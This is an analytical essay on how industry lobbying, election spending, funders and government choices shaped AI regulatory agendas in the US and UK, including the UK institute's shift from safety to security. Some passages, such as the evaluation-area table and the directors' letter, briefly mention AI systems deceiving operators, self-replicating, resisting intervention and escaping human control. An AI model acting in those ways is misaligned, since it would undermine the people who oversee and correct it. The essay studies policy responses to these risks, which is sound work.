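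Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. Expert testimony is good evidence that a channel of influence exists, especially when the expert was present or records support the account. Two interviewees independently described how Cédric O, a former French official, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an EU AI Act exemption that would have covered the company.

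The count of 15 out of 17 measures how widely these experts shared a view, not how much companies changed any agency's priorities. The experts were not a random sample, and all of them chose from a list that already included agenda-setting. Even if they had been a random sample of AI policy experts, the true share naming agenda-setting could have been anywhere from about 64% to 99%. Experts who attend the same events may also repeat one another, as the officials do in a model of informational cascades.

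Capture is harder to prove than influence, because proving it means showing what officials would have done without the companies and agreeing on what the public interest required. The interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation. Most of them did not think American policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against concluding that it had. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, go much further and call the companies' control of narrative and regulation a significant threat to the rule of law.

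Most interviewees also feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, though public debate focuses mainly on big companies seeking strict rules to keep out small rivals. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, agrees that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. It adds that a central regulator would face pressure from many other groups whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies.

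### Lobbyists and election money

American law requires companies to disclose what they spend on federal lobbying. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) adds up the filings of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia and finds that together they spent 61% more from July to September 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Older technology companies still spend more. Meta spent $5.9 million in those three months of 2026, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million, compared with $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI, according to Financial Times figures cited in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

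Much larger sums went into the midterm elections of November 2026, mainly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts what AI companies, executives and investors gave to these committees and to groups that don't disclose their donors. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports what the committees spent on congressional races.

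| What the figure counts | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | July–September 2026 | About $7.5 million |
| The same three companies' lobbying | January 2024–September 2026 | About $37 million |
| Gifts to political committees and undisclosed-donor groups | Before the midterms, as of late September 2026 | Over $180 million |
| AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats | 2026 election cycle | $79 million |

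The gifts exceed the spending partly because some of the money went unspent or paid for other political work. None of these totals shows how much was spent on any particular risk. Lobbying reports list subjects and bills but don't divide the money between them, so a company's total can cover chip exports, data centres and child safety.

Two networks dominated the AI spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and its other large donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit associated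 with Public First, on condition that none of the money was spent on elections.

Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act on frontier models, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Stan puts the spending at more than $8.1 million against him and about $15 million for him, while Sledge gives a combined $21.3 million. By either count, there was money on both sides, so the head of one advocacy group was wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

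Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). If he is right, spending meant to punish him for regulating AI helped put AI regulation on the agenda.

The networks then became more cautious. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina, who lost after her opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, so the party's poor showing that night may explain these results better than voters' views on AI do.

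Election spending can also influence lawmakers when it doesn't win elections. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that cryptocurrency committees, whose methods the AI networks copied, get much of their leverage from lawmakers' fear of them. One of Wei's interviewees described a similar effect in AI, saying that when Andreessen's firm announced in 2023 that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology, many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Election records don't show when fear of such spending keeps a legislator from introducing a bill. The defeats of 2026 may have reduced that fear.

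### Funders, fellows, unions and parents

Wei and colleagues looked only at harmful influence by companies, but other groups use many of the same channels.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, has given hundreds of millions of dollars to AI safety work. It funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. In October 2023 Politico reported critics' complaints that this network was steering Congress towards catastrophic risks and away from present harms such as bias. Horizon denied pursuing a policy agenda. RAND, the research organisation where Wei was a fellow, received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023.

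Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies also funded a group of AI specialists as fellows in Senate offices through a scientific association. The former staffer in Wei's study thought technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme kinds of regulation less likely.

A grant-maker usually has less to gain financially from a rule than a company does, although Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. But financial interest matters less for agenda-setting than for the content of a rule. A fellow who believes that engineered pandemics are the greatest danger will tend to brief a senator about them, whoever pays the salary. Such briefings could well influence what offices work on, since state legislative offices responded to expert information in Schiff and Schiff's experiment. However, nobody has published a comparison of offices with and without these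 fellows, so the critics' claim that present harms received less attention as a result remains untested.

Staff also move between companies and safety institutes, and those who come from companies bring expertise mainly in frontier risks. The American and British institutes recruited the safety researchers Christiano and Irving, who had both worked at OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, later joined Anthropic. The institutes had few places outside the companies to find people who could test frontier models.

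Civil-rights organisations such as the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights have pushed for attention to discrimination in hiring, housing, credit and policing. Child-safety campaigners, including Common Sense Media and bereaved parents, have focused on companion chatbots and sexual images.

Unions have drawn attention to the risks of job loss, surveillance at work and dismissal by software, and Britain's union federation joined the civil-society groups that criticised the narrow focus of the Bletchley summit. Unions also have interests of their own. The Teamsters, for example, cite road safety when they ask for laws that keep human drivers in self-driving lorries, but such laws would also protect their members' jobs.

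Some groups have campaigned on both present harms and frontier risks, so classifying them by their latest campaign can be misleading. Encode, a youth-led organisation, began in 2020 by opposing the use of risk-scoring algorithms in California's bail system, and later sponsored the state's bills on frontier models.

### Do companies talk up distant risks or resist frontier rules?

Critics claim that AI companies promote distant risks to avoid rules on the products they sell now. Critics also make the opposing claim that the companies resist frontier rules because those rules bind them most.

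OpenAI's record is some of the best evidence for the distraction claim. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to license the most powerful models. Time later reported that, less than a year before this request, the company had argued to European officials that its general-purpose systems should not automatically count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The high-risk category brings duties for products already in use.

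But distant danger is not the industry's main message. Wei's interviewees mostly heard from companies about China, growth and innovation. One said that companies promote "the builders" as people who know AI too well to fear it. Leading the Future, the biggest AI political network, opposes strict frontier rules and does not campaign on catastrophic risk. So the claim that companies talk about distant danger as a distraction can be true of some companies at most.

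There is more evidence of resistance to frontier rules. Interviewees described attempts to raise the computing threshold in the EU AI Act, so that fewer models would count as advanced, and to move duties from the companies that build models to those that use them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models. Anthropic is a partial exception, since it endorsed the later and milder SB 53. Wei and colleagues note that some companies favour regulation in public but are much less supportive in private.

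Companies also fight strict rules on present harms, so their resistance to frontier rules doesn't show that frontier rules constrain them most. Five California bills offer a rough comparison.

| Bill | Risk | Main requirement | Governor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Frontier | Safety plans, a way to shut models down, liability | Vetoed |
| SB 53 (2025) | Frontier | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents | Signed |
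| AB 1064 (2025) | Present | Keep children off companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them | Vetoed |
| SB 7 (2025) | Present | Limit dismissal and discipline by software alone | Vetoed |
| SB 243 (2025) | Present | Suicide protocols and reminders that a chatbot is not human | Signed |

The governor signed the milder bills and vetoed the stricter ones, whether they concerned frontier risks or present harms. This fits a simpler explanation, that companies resist any expensive rule and use whichever argument helps. The pattern doesn't prove this, because the governor had his own reasons, such as his concern that AB 1064 might lead companies to ban minors from chatbots altogether. A better test would compare one company's private positions on two bills that would cost it about the same, one on frontier risks and one on present harms.

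### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill on AI safety that Anthropic had been circulating to congressional offices. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would check the developers, who could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

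Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. Both require outside evaluators, but under Anthropic's draft the evaluators would certify themselves. The lawyer Charlie Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgement. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the court would have to consider the harm of blocking a model but would not be instructed to consider the harm of leaving it available. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI.

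Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted and that its damage threshold came from California law. He said that a power to halt models needs safeguards against abuse, but that the bar should not be too high for the power to be used. He promised to revise the section on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not satisfied. He accepts that abuse is a real danger, and notes that a court could issue a temporary order without warning the company. But he thinks the government should be able to stop a model first and argue the case afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI would be irreversible.

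The draft would also have fixed the Commerce Department's agenda by listing three sources of danger to look for and giving it no reason to look for others. According to Hashim, the department could never have set its own standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could have added a fourth danger, and this kind of legal lock-in also kept the EPA's priorities in place.

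The draft fits neither of the two claims about companies very well. It concerned catastrophic risk but expressly left state child-safety laws in force, so it would have done little to protect current products from regulation. It would also have put new federal duties on Anthropic, and Hashim considers its provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act. The draft would have added to frontier regulation compared with having no law, but reduced it compared with the FRONTIER Act and the stronger state laws that Hashim expected.

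Hashim blames business interests and Anthropic's wish to protect itself from a hostile administration. Either motive would lead to much the same text, so readers can't tell from the draft alone which mattered more.

### What groups ask for and what officials adopt

Public consultations leave a better record than private meetings. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information issued by ten US federal agencies. They removed short comments, duplicates from mass campaigns and other unsuitable material, leaving 2,664 to analyse. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

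For comments of the same length, universities, governments and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and legal sources than businesses did. This counts against the idea, raised by only one of Wei's interviewees, that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material in public comments. However, a company that can get a private meeting has less need to cite evidence in a public comment. The filter also removed more than 8,000 short comments from individuals, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary citizens.

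Tran and colleagues did not measure whether agencies adopted what the commenters wanted. The research they review on other subjects is mixed. Some studies find that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, while computational studies of large numbers of comments find weak links at best between requests and results. In 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them, perhaps to protect the rule in court.

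Counting granted requests could easily mislead, because some of them may already have been in the officials' draft. Suppose companies and civil society groups each make 100 requests about an AI rule, and the final rule includes 60 of the companies' requests and 20 of civil society's. The companies would appear three times as influential. If the draft already contained 50 of the companies' 60 and five of civil society's 20, however, the consultation added at most ten changes for companies and 15 for civil society. Researchers would still have to find out how the 50 got into the draft. One of Wei's European interviewees thought that the period before anyone writes a proposal might be the most important, because it determines what the law looks like.

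## The United Kingdom: from AI safety to AI security

The agenda of Britain's institute is unusually easy to trace because ministers and managers published their plans at almost every stage. Those plans began to favour frontier risk before the institute existed.

In April 2023 the government announced a £100 million taskforce. According to a ministerial statement, the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), it was meant to help Britain adopt "the next generation of safe AI". It was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce, after the large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many uses. On 7 September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to stress its role in evaluating the risks of the most capable models, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute. The taskforce's other two jobs, finding public-sector uses for AI and building up Britain's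 own AI capabilities, stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The first work the new body gave up was therefore promoting AI rather than addressing present harms.

Hiring also favoured expertise in frontier AI. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the taskforce, found one frontier AI researcher in a department of about 1,500 civil servants when he arrived in June 2023. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported a team with more than 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI. By early 2024 Hogarth was using that total as the institute's main performance measure, and hiring an expert on employment discrimination would not have raised it. The first seven members of the advisory board included three national security officials, among them the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, but nobody from a union or a civil-rights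 group.

### Bletchley and the open letter

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the UK government hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its introduction for participants, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), limits the main discussion to two kinds of risk: misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. The organisers left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to national governments and bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, because they did not want a small meeting of about 100 people to duplicate that work.

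Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners criticised it in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group coordinated the letter. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO among the signatories. They called the summit a "closed door event" preoccupied with speculation about remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". The harms they cited were dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling of loan applicants, and discredited predictive policing.

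The letter objected both to who attended and to what they would discuss. More union seats would have addressed the first complaint but not necessarily changed the agenda. The signatories also argued that dealing with today's harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones, so they did not accept that officials had to choose between them. The organisers' best defence was that other bodies would handle the issues left off the agenda, but the strength of that defence depended on those bodies' funding and powers.

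Participants at the summit singled out misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as particularly pressing. But the chair's statement, which the UK government published afterwards, also records suggestions that wider social risks might be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality.

### Societal harms on the founding list

The institute's mission to "minimise surprise" was broad enough to include present harms, and its first list of evaluation areas included societal impacts. Ministers predicted in the UK government's founding paper that "existing harms caused by current systems will likely increase" as AI spread. They planned to study some of these harms after a model's release, using incident reports and data on how people used it. They also suggested tools for finding bias in training data and a way for the public to report harm.

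The open letter was probably not the reason those harms were on the list, since the taskforce had already announced in September that two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, would help it develop social evaluations.

By February 2024 the description of the institute's work on societal impacts had narrowed. In *AI Safety Institute*, his third progress report, Hogarth (2024) still named societal impacts as one of four areas for testing and announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would lead the work. He described it as studying how interacting with AI affects people and what tasks they use it for, but did not mention bias, privacy or discrimination. The description was not exhaustive, so the institute may still have planned to study them.

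Two departures in the same report show how little one can read into individual appointments, since the institute lost an expert from each side of the dispute over present harms and frontier risks. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's work on the ethics of machine learning, would no longer become a research director as announced, though she and the institute agreed to look for other ways to collaborate. David Krueger, who works on AI alignment, went back to academia.

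### The change of name

On 14 February 2025, fifteen months after the institute opened, Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its mission without a vote in Parliament. Kyle was science secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, names chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the risks the institute should concentrate on. It says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", the line critics quoted most. Kyle also launched a team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

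In the same announcement, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said that its focus "from the start has been on security". If they were right, the institute hadn't been working much on bias, and the instruction to leave it alone changed little. But that would also mean that less work was done on societal harms than was promised in the long list of them in 2023.

Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that his department was addressing bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI, and through work on AI assurance, meaning checks that systems are safe and reliable. He also wrote that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute, but cited no survey. Loss of control stayed within the institute's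 remit, and Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

Critics raised different objections to the new mission. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) focuses on the partnership with defence scientists and warns that using frontier AI in national security creates its own security risks. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* welcomed fast action on crime but feared that the government would not address harms it had promised to tackle, including effects on inequality, jobs and the environment.

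### The list of 2023 and the agenda of 2025

The AI Security Institute set out its new priorities in *Our Research Agenda* in May 2025. The table compares them with the evaluation areas from November 2023.

| Founding list, 2023 | Research agenda, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-criminality | Cyber misuse, with more than 80 automated tests; a separate programme on crime | Grew |
| Biological and chemical science | Dual-use science, details withheld | Stayed; size unknown |
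| Weapons acquisition | No separate entry | Unclear |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Human influence, with experiments on volunteers | Grew |
| Large-scale disinformation | One item on the mass spread of AI-generated content | Shrank |
| Psychological effects | Emotional bonds with chatbots; effects of AI advice on wellbeing | Stayed, with more detail |
| Democracy and trust in institutions | Political manipulation; disruption of institutions in general | Shrank |
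| Privacy | One study touching on chatbots that extract personal information | Almost vanished |
| Biased outputs and systemic discrimination | Nothing | Vanished |
| Weak safeguards | A dedicated team, expert attacks on models, prizes for finding flaws | Grew |
| Deceiving operators, self-replication, resisting intervention | Autonomous systems, control and alignment, including 50 tasks on self-replication | Grew |
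| AI that helps create more powerful AI | No separate entry | Unclear |
| Not listed | Job market changes, overreliance, interacting AI agents, critical infrastructure | New |
| Not listed | Child sexual abuse images | New; still exploratory |

"Grew" and "shrank" describe how much space and detail each subject received. The agenda is much longer than the founding list, so most subjects would look bigger in it even if the teams working on them had not grown. The institute said it could not publish the full scope of its research because some of it is sensitive. That could easily explain why work on weapons is missing, but it is unlikely to explain why work on discrimination is.

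The agenda still covered some present harms. Fraud and abuse images gained a place, as did some broad economic effects that the founding list had left out. The institute planned to track overreliance on AI and threats to economic stability from a changing labour market, under the heading "societal resilience". A study of safety institutes had found that phrase on the institute's website in 2024, but the agenda calls the activity new for 2025, so the heading apparently appeared before much of the work had been done.

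The managers wrote that they chose risks that met three criteria: the risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, the most advanced models make it worse, and a government research body is well placed to address it. These criteria favour weapons risks over discrimination, but they don't obviously favour labour market risks over discrimination. A biased model could also cause widespread harm if millions of employers and landlords consulted it. Kyle's instruction is a better explanation than the criteria for why bias was left out.

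### New words and new work

Some of the wording changed with no known change in the work, and some of the work changed without new wording. Tests of cyber skills, chemistry, autonomous action and safeguards ran under both names, so the switch from "safety" to "security" mostly relabelled them. But the criminal misuse team did new work. Its staff built a large set of requests for help with crimes, such as hiding embezzlement from auditors, and measured how often models gave substantial answers.

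Removing bias from the remit changed what the institute was allowed to do, but perhaps not what its staff did each day. The institute's published tests had already left out societal impacts by May 2024, nine months before Kyle's announcement.

It is unclear whether security work crowded out work on bias. An earlier plan like the founding list could help estimate *B\**, the staff that bias would otherwise have had, but the list gives no numbers, and managers may have dropped the planned bias work before the renaming. The published documents also don't show anyone moving from bias to crime. The record therefore establishes only that the institute neglected bias from 2025 on ministers' orders.

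The UK case is also weak evidence of lock-in. A Conservative government set up the institute, and a Labour one changed its name but kept its specialists, as Pierson's account of path dependence would predict. But Kyle seems to have wanted the expertise he inherited, and there is no sign that anything stopped him from choosing a different priority.

### What the institute gets and what regulators get

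Ministers justified the institute's narrow remit by pointing to other bodies, so those bodies' resources matter. Britain has no single AI regulator. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, Ofcom regulates communications, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) polices markets, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces discrimination law.

In its spending plans, DSIT (2025) allotted the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year for the following four years, which it described as enough to maintain current operations. The total is £306 million over five years, about three times the £100 million until 2030 that outside researchers reported in 2024. But the yearly amount falls by 9% after the first year and then stays flat. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million will buy about 6% less in 2029/30 than in 2026/27.

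Regulators received much smaller special grants for AI. ITPro's *The UK government wants to upskill regulators* reports that they got £10 million in early 2024 for tools to monitor AI's risks and opportunities in fields from health care to finance. The UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* reports another £2.7 million for regulators' AI skills. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a joint body of Ofcom, the CMA, the ICO and the Financial Conduct Authority, won £800,000 for an online library of rules for innovators, according to DRCF (2025).

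| Recipient | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £66 million in 2025/26 | All its work |
| AI Security Institute | £60 million a year to 2029/30 | All its work |
| Regulators in several sectors | £10 million, announced in 2024 | Tools for monitoring AI |
| Regulators | £2.7 million | AI skills, to simplify regulation and speed up new products |
| The four regulators' joint forum | £0.8 million, awarded in 2025 | A digital library for innovators |
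| EHRC | £17.1 million a year | Its entire budget, for all equality and human rights work |

The £10 million and £2.7 million together equal less than a fifth of one year's budget for the institute. Regulators also pay for AI work from their ordinary budgets, so this comparison understates their resources. Ofcom employs about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, according to evidence in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), while the AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. There is no comparable published figure for what the ICO or the CMA spends on AI.

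The EHRC is the most clearly short of money. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told the committee in February 2026 that its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was considered the minimum it needed to carry out its legal duties. She said its spending power had fallen by 35% over ten years, and she expected only a small budget increase in the coming year. The institute's budget for 2025/26 was nearly four times the EHRC's, although the EHRC also covers disability access, equal pay reporting and much else besides AI.

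Stephenson cited the tax authority's use of AI as an example of what can go wrong in a less closely regulated area. The authority had used it to look for parents who claimed child benefit after leaving the country, but in 63% of the cases the parents had not permanently left. Some had returned by land from Ireland to Northern Ireland, so the travel data didn't show them coming home. Open Rights Group had warned in 2023 that public bodies were already exposing people to automated errors like these.

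None of this shows that the institute's funding came out of the regulators' budgets. The EHRC's budget had already been frozen for more than a decade when the institute opened. Protection from present harms also competed with economic growth, not only with work on frontier risk. Ministers justified the £2.7 million partly by the prospect of getting products to market faster, and the committee's chair noted that regulators now had to balance safety against a new duty to support growth. *AI regulation in the UK*, a survey by the law firm Bird & Bird, found that some regulators had been slower than others to take account of developments in AI. This could be because of frozen budgets or a lack of interest.

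### Ofcom and the Grok images

In January 2026 there was a scandal over people using Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Another body, Ofcom, responded to this present harm, and by 4 February it was investigating X under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect users from illegal material. Andrew Breeze, who directs Ofcom's policy on online safety technology, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that one question was whether X had properly considered people's privacy.

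The institute had taken up a closely related risk a year earlier, when Kyle made abuse images one of the criminal misuse team's first subjects. But the institute could only research safeguards and advise companies, whereas Ofcom could investigate a platform. A risk can therefore be on a safety institute's agenda for a year without anyone in government using legal powers against it.

The case fits Kingdon's account of policy windows fairly well. The images made the problem visible, Parliament had already passed a law that applied to X, and politicians wanted action. The day before Ofcom gave evidence, 50 MPs wrote to the science secretary about the effects of such technologies on people, especially children. Ofcom also had specialists who could start at once. Without that law, the same scandal might have led only to a consultation.

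Even so, the images fell within Ofcom's remit partly because of where people made and shared them. Ofcom regulates particular uses of AI in the sectors Parliament assigned to it. Breeze said some of the new things chatbots and image generators do were not clearly covered by the online safety rules. Ofcom might have found it harder to investigate a separate app that produced identical images but did not let users share them.

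The Equality Act also covers discrimination by employers' hiring software. But a rejected applicant usually has no image to show a newspaper, and the EHRC has far less money than Ofcom to look for unreported cases. So the Grok case supports ministers' claim that other bodies can deal with present harms, but only when people can see the harm and the regulator can afford to act. It also doesn't show what work Ofcom's staff put aside to investigate X.

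### November 2026

By autumn 2026 the institute had unusually direct access to the centre of government because its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. She left both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons but stayed on as the institute's vice-chair and as an adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). American companies had also recently kept new models from the institute's testers for weeks at the White House's request.

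Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, reported in October that calls for regulation were already growing and asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose.

In the last week of November, a cyberattack took down services at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, said the attack's speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools, though investigations were continuing. He also said there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

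On Saturday 28 November Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The next day the institute's two directors, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned him in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Companies were already using AI to build their next models, and the directors saw evidence that this was speeding up development. They believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but said they "remain highly uncertain". Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes their further warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way, so the prime minister might be surprised even though the institute was created to minimise surprise.

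Burnham had the letter published on 30 November, the day he appeared before a committee of senior members of Parliament. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists his measures. Several concern cyberattacks: an investigation at the DWP, a rapid review of every department's defences, and an amendment committing the government to consider whether its own services should come under a pending cyber security law. The others concern advanced AI itself: a Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair, and a promise to seek a "Manchester Compact" while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

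The compact would have four "guardrails":

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. None of the four guardrails mentions discrimination or jobs, although rules on incident reporting and independent checks could cover both if negotiators defined the risks broadly.

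The Budget had also provided £500 million, on top of £200 million from the last spending review. The money is for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement does not divide the sum between these purposes, so it should not all be counted as money for the institute or for frontier risk. Some of the work it funds, such as protecting hospitals from criminals who already use AI, addresses a present harm.

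### Whether early capacity or events caused the attention

Events explain the timing better than the institute's expertise does. The institute had worked on loss of control since 2023, but no prime minister had created a Cabinet committee on AI in response to its reports, so its expertise alone can't explain a change that happened in one week. Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had become a prominent issue since July.

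The attack on the DWP is not a complete explanation either. Budgets take weeks to prepare, so an attack in late November is unlikely to account for much of the £500 million. The attack gave Burnham an obvious reason to strengthen government computers, but it was not direct evidence that AI was about to build its successors. The warning about that came from the institute and, according to Burnham, from his talks with the heads of AI companies. The institute's capacity may therefore have influenced the content of his proposals more than their timing.

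It is unclear how much the institute added. Burnham could have heard about self-improving AI from Amodei and Hassabis alone, but they lead companies that compete to build it, so an assessment from the government's own staff may have carried more weight. The institute also had people who could draft technical standards within weeks, which a ministry without specialists could hardly have promised. This ability is another example of Kingdon's ready remedy, though for a somewhat different problem than the attack.

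The founding list had mentioned AI that helps create more powerful AI, but the 2025 agenda gave it no entry of its own. By November 2026 it was the main subject of the directors' letter. The 2025 omission also counts against the simple explanation that an early priority reinforced itself until it reached the Cabinet. Either the institute had kept working on the subject out of public view, or general technical skill and contacts with companies let its staff turn to it quickly when the evidence changed.

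Dated drafts would help distinguish these explanations. If officials wrote the guardrail on human control while planning the G20 presidency in the summer, the attack only gave Burnham an occasion to announce it. If they added it in the last days of November, the letter and the calls to company leaders matter much more. The best evidence so far of crowding out in Britain would be a summer plan that covered jobs or discrimination before officials removed those subjects to make room for self-improving AI.

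## The United States: priorities across two administrations

Britain's institute kept most of its work when Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024. The change of president in the United States on 20 January 2025 is a harder test of whether elections reset priorities. Donald Trump repealed Joe Biden's main order on AI that day, as the Republican platform had promised. Kingdon would expect the new administration to bring new priorities, whereas Pierson would expect expertise and law to keep the old ones in place. Each expectation held for some of the topics.

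### Biden's order and the first institute

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 because Congress had required one in a January 2021 law. The framework is voluntary. It describes seven qualities of trustworthy AI, including safety, security, privacy and fairness, without ranking them. Its recommendations include giving priority to diversity in managing AI risks and documenting the environmental impact of training a model. In July 2024, NIST published a companion document on generative AI that lists 12 risks, including help with weapons, false information and environmental damage.

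Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Other sections assigned agencies work on discrimination in housing and criminal justice, job losses, privacy, medical AI and labels for AI-generated content. The order therefore covered both present harms and frontier risks, but its main legal duty for developers concerned frontier models.

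The US AI Safety Institute, which the government announced two days later, soon had a narrower agenda than the order. In November 2024 it set up a task force on national security risks with the defence and energy departments and other agencies. That month it and its British counterpart also published tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, the model's ability to develop software and AI, and the strength of its safeguards. Tests of OpenAI's o1 followed in December. Neither set measured discrimination. NIST ran a separate programme on AI's effects on people and society, so the institute's managers may have thought colleagues were dealing with discrimination there.

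### What survived 2025

On 23 January 2025 Trump signed a second order, which told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan within 180 days. The revocation of Biden's order ended the reporting duty for large models. It left NIST's framework in place, because that is based on an Act of Congress, and it did not cancel the institute's agreements with companies.

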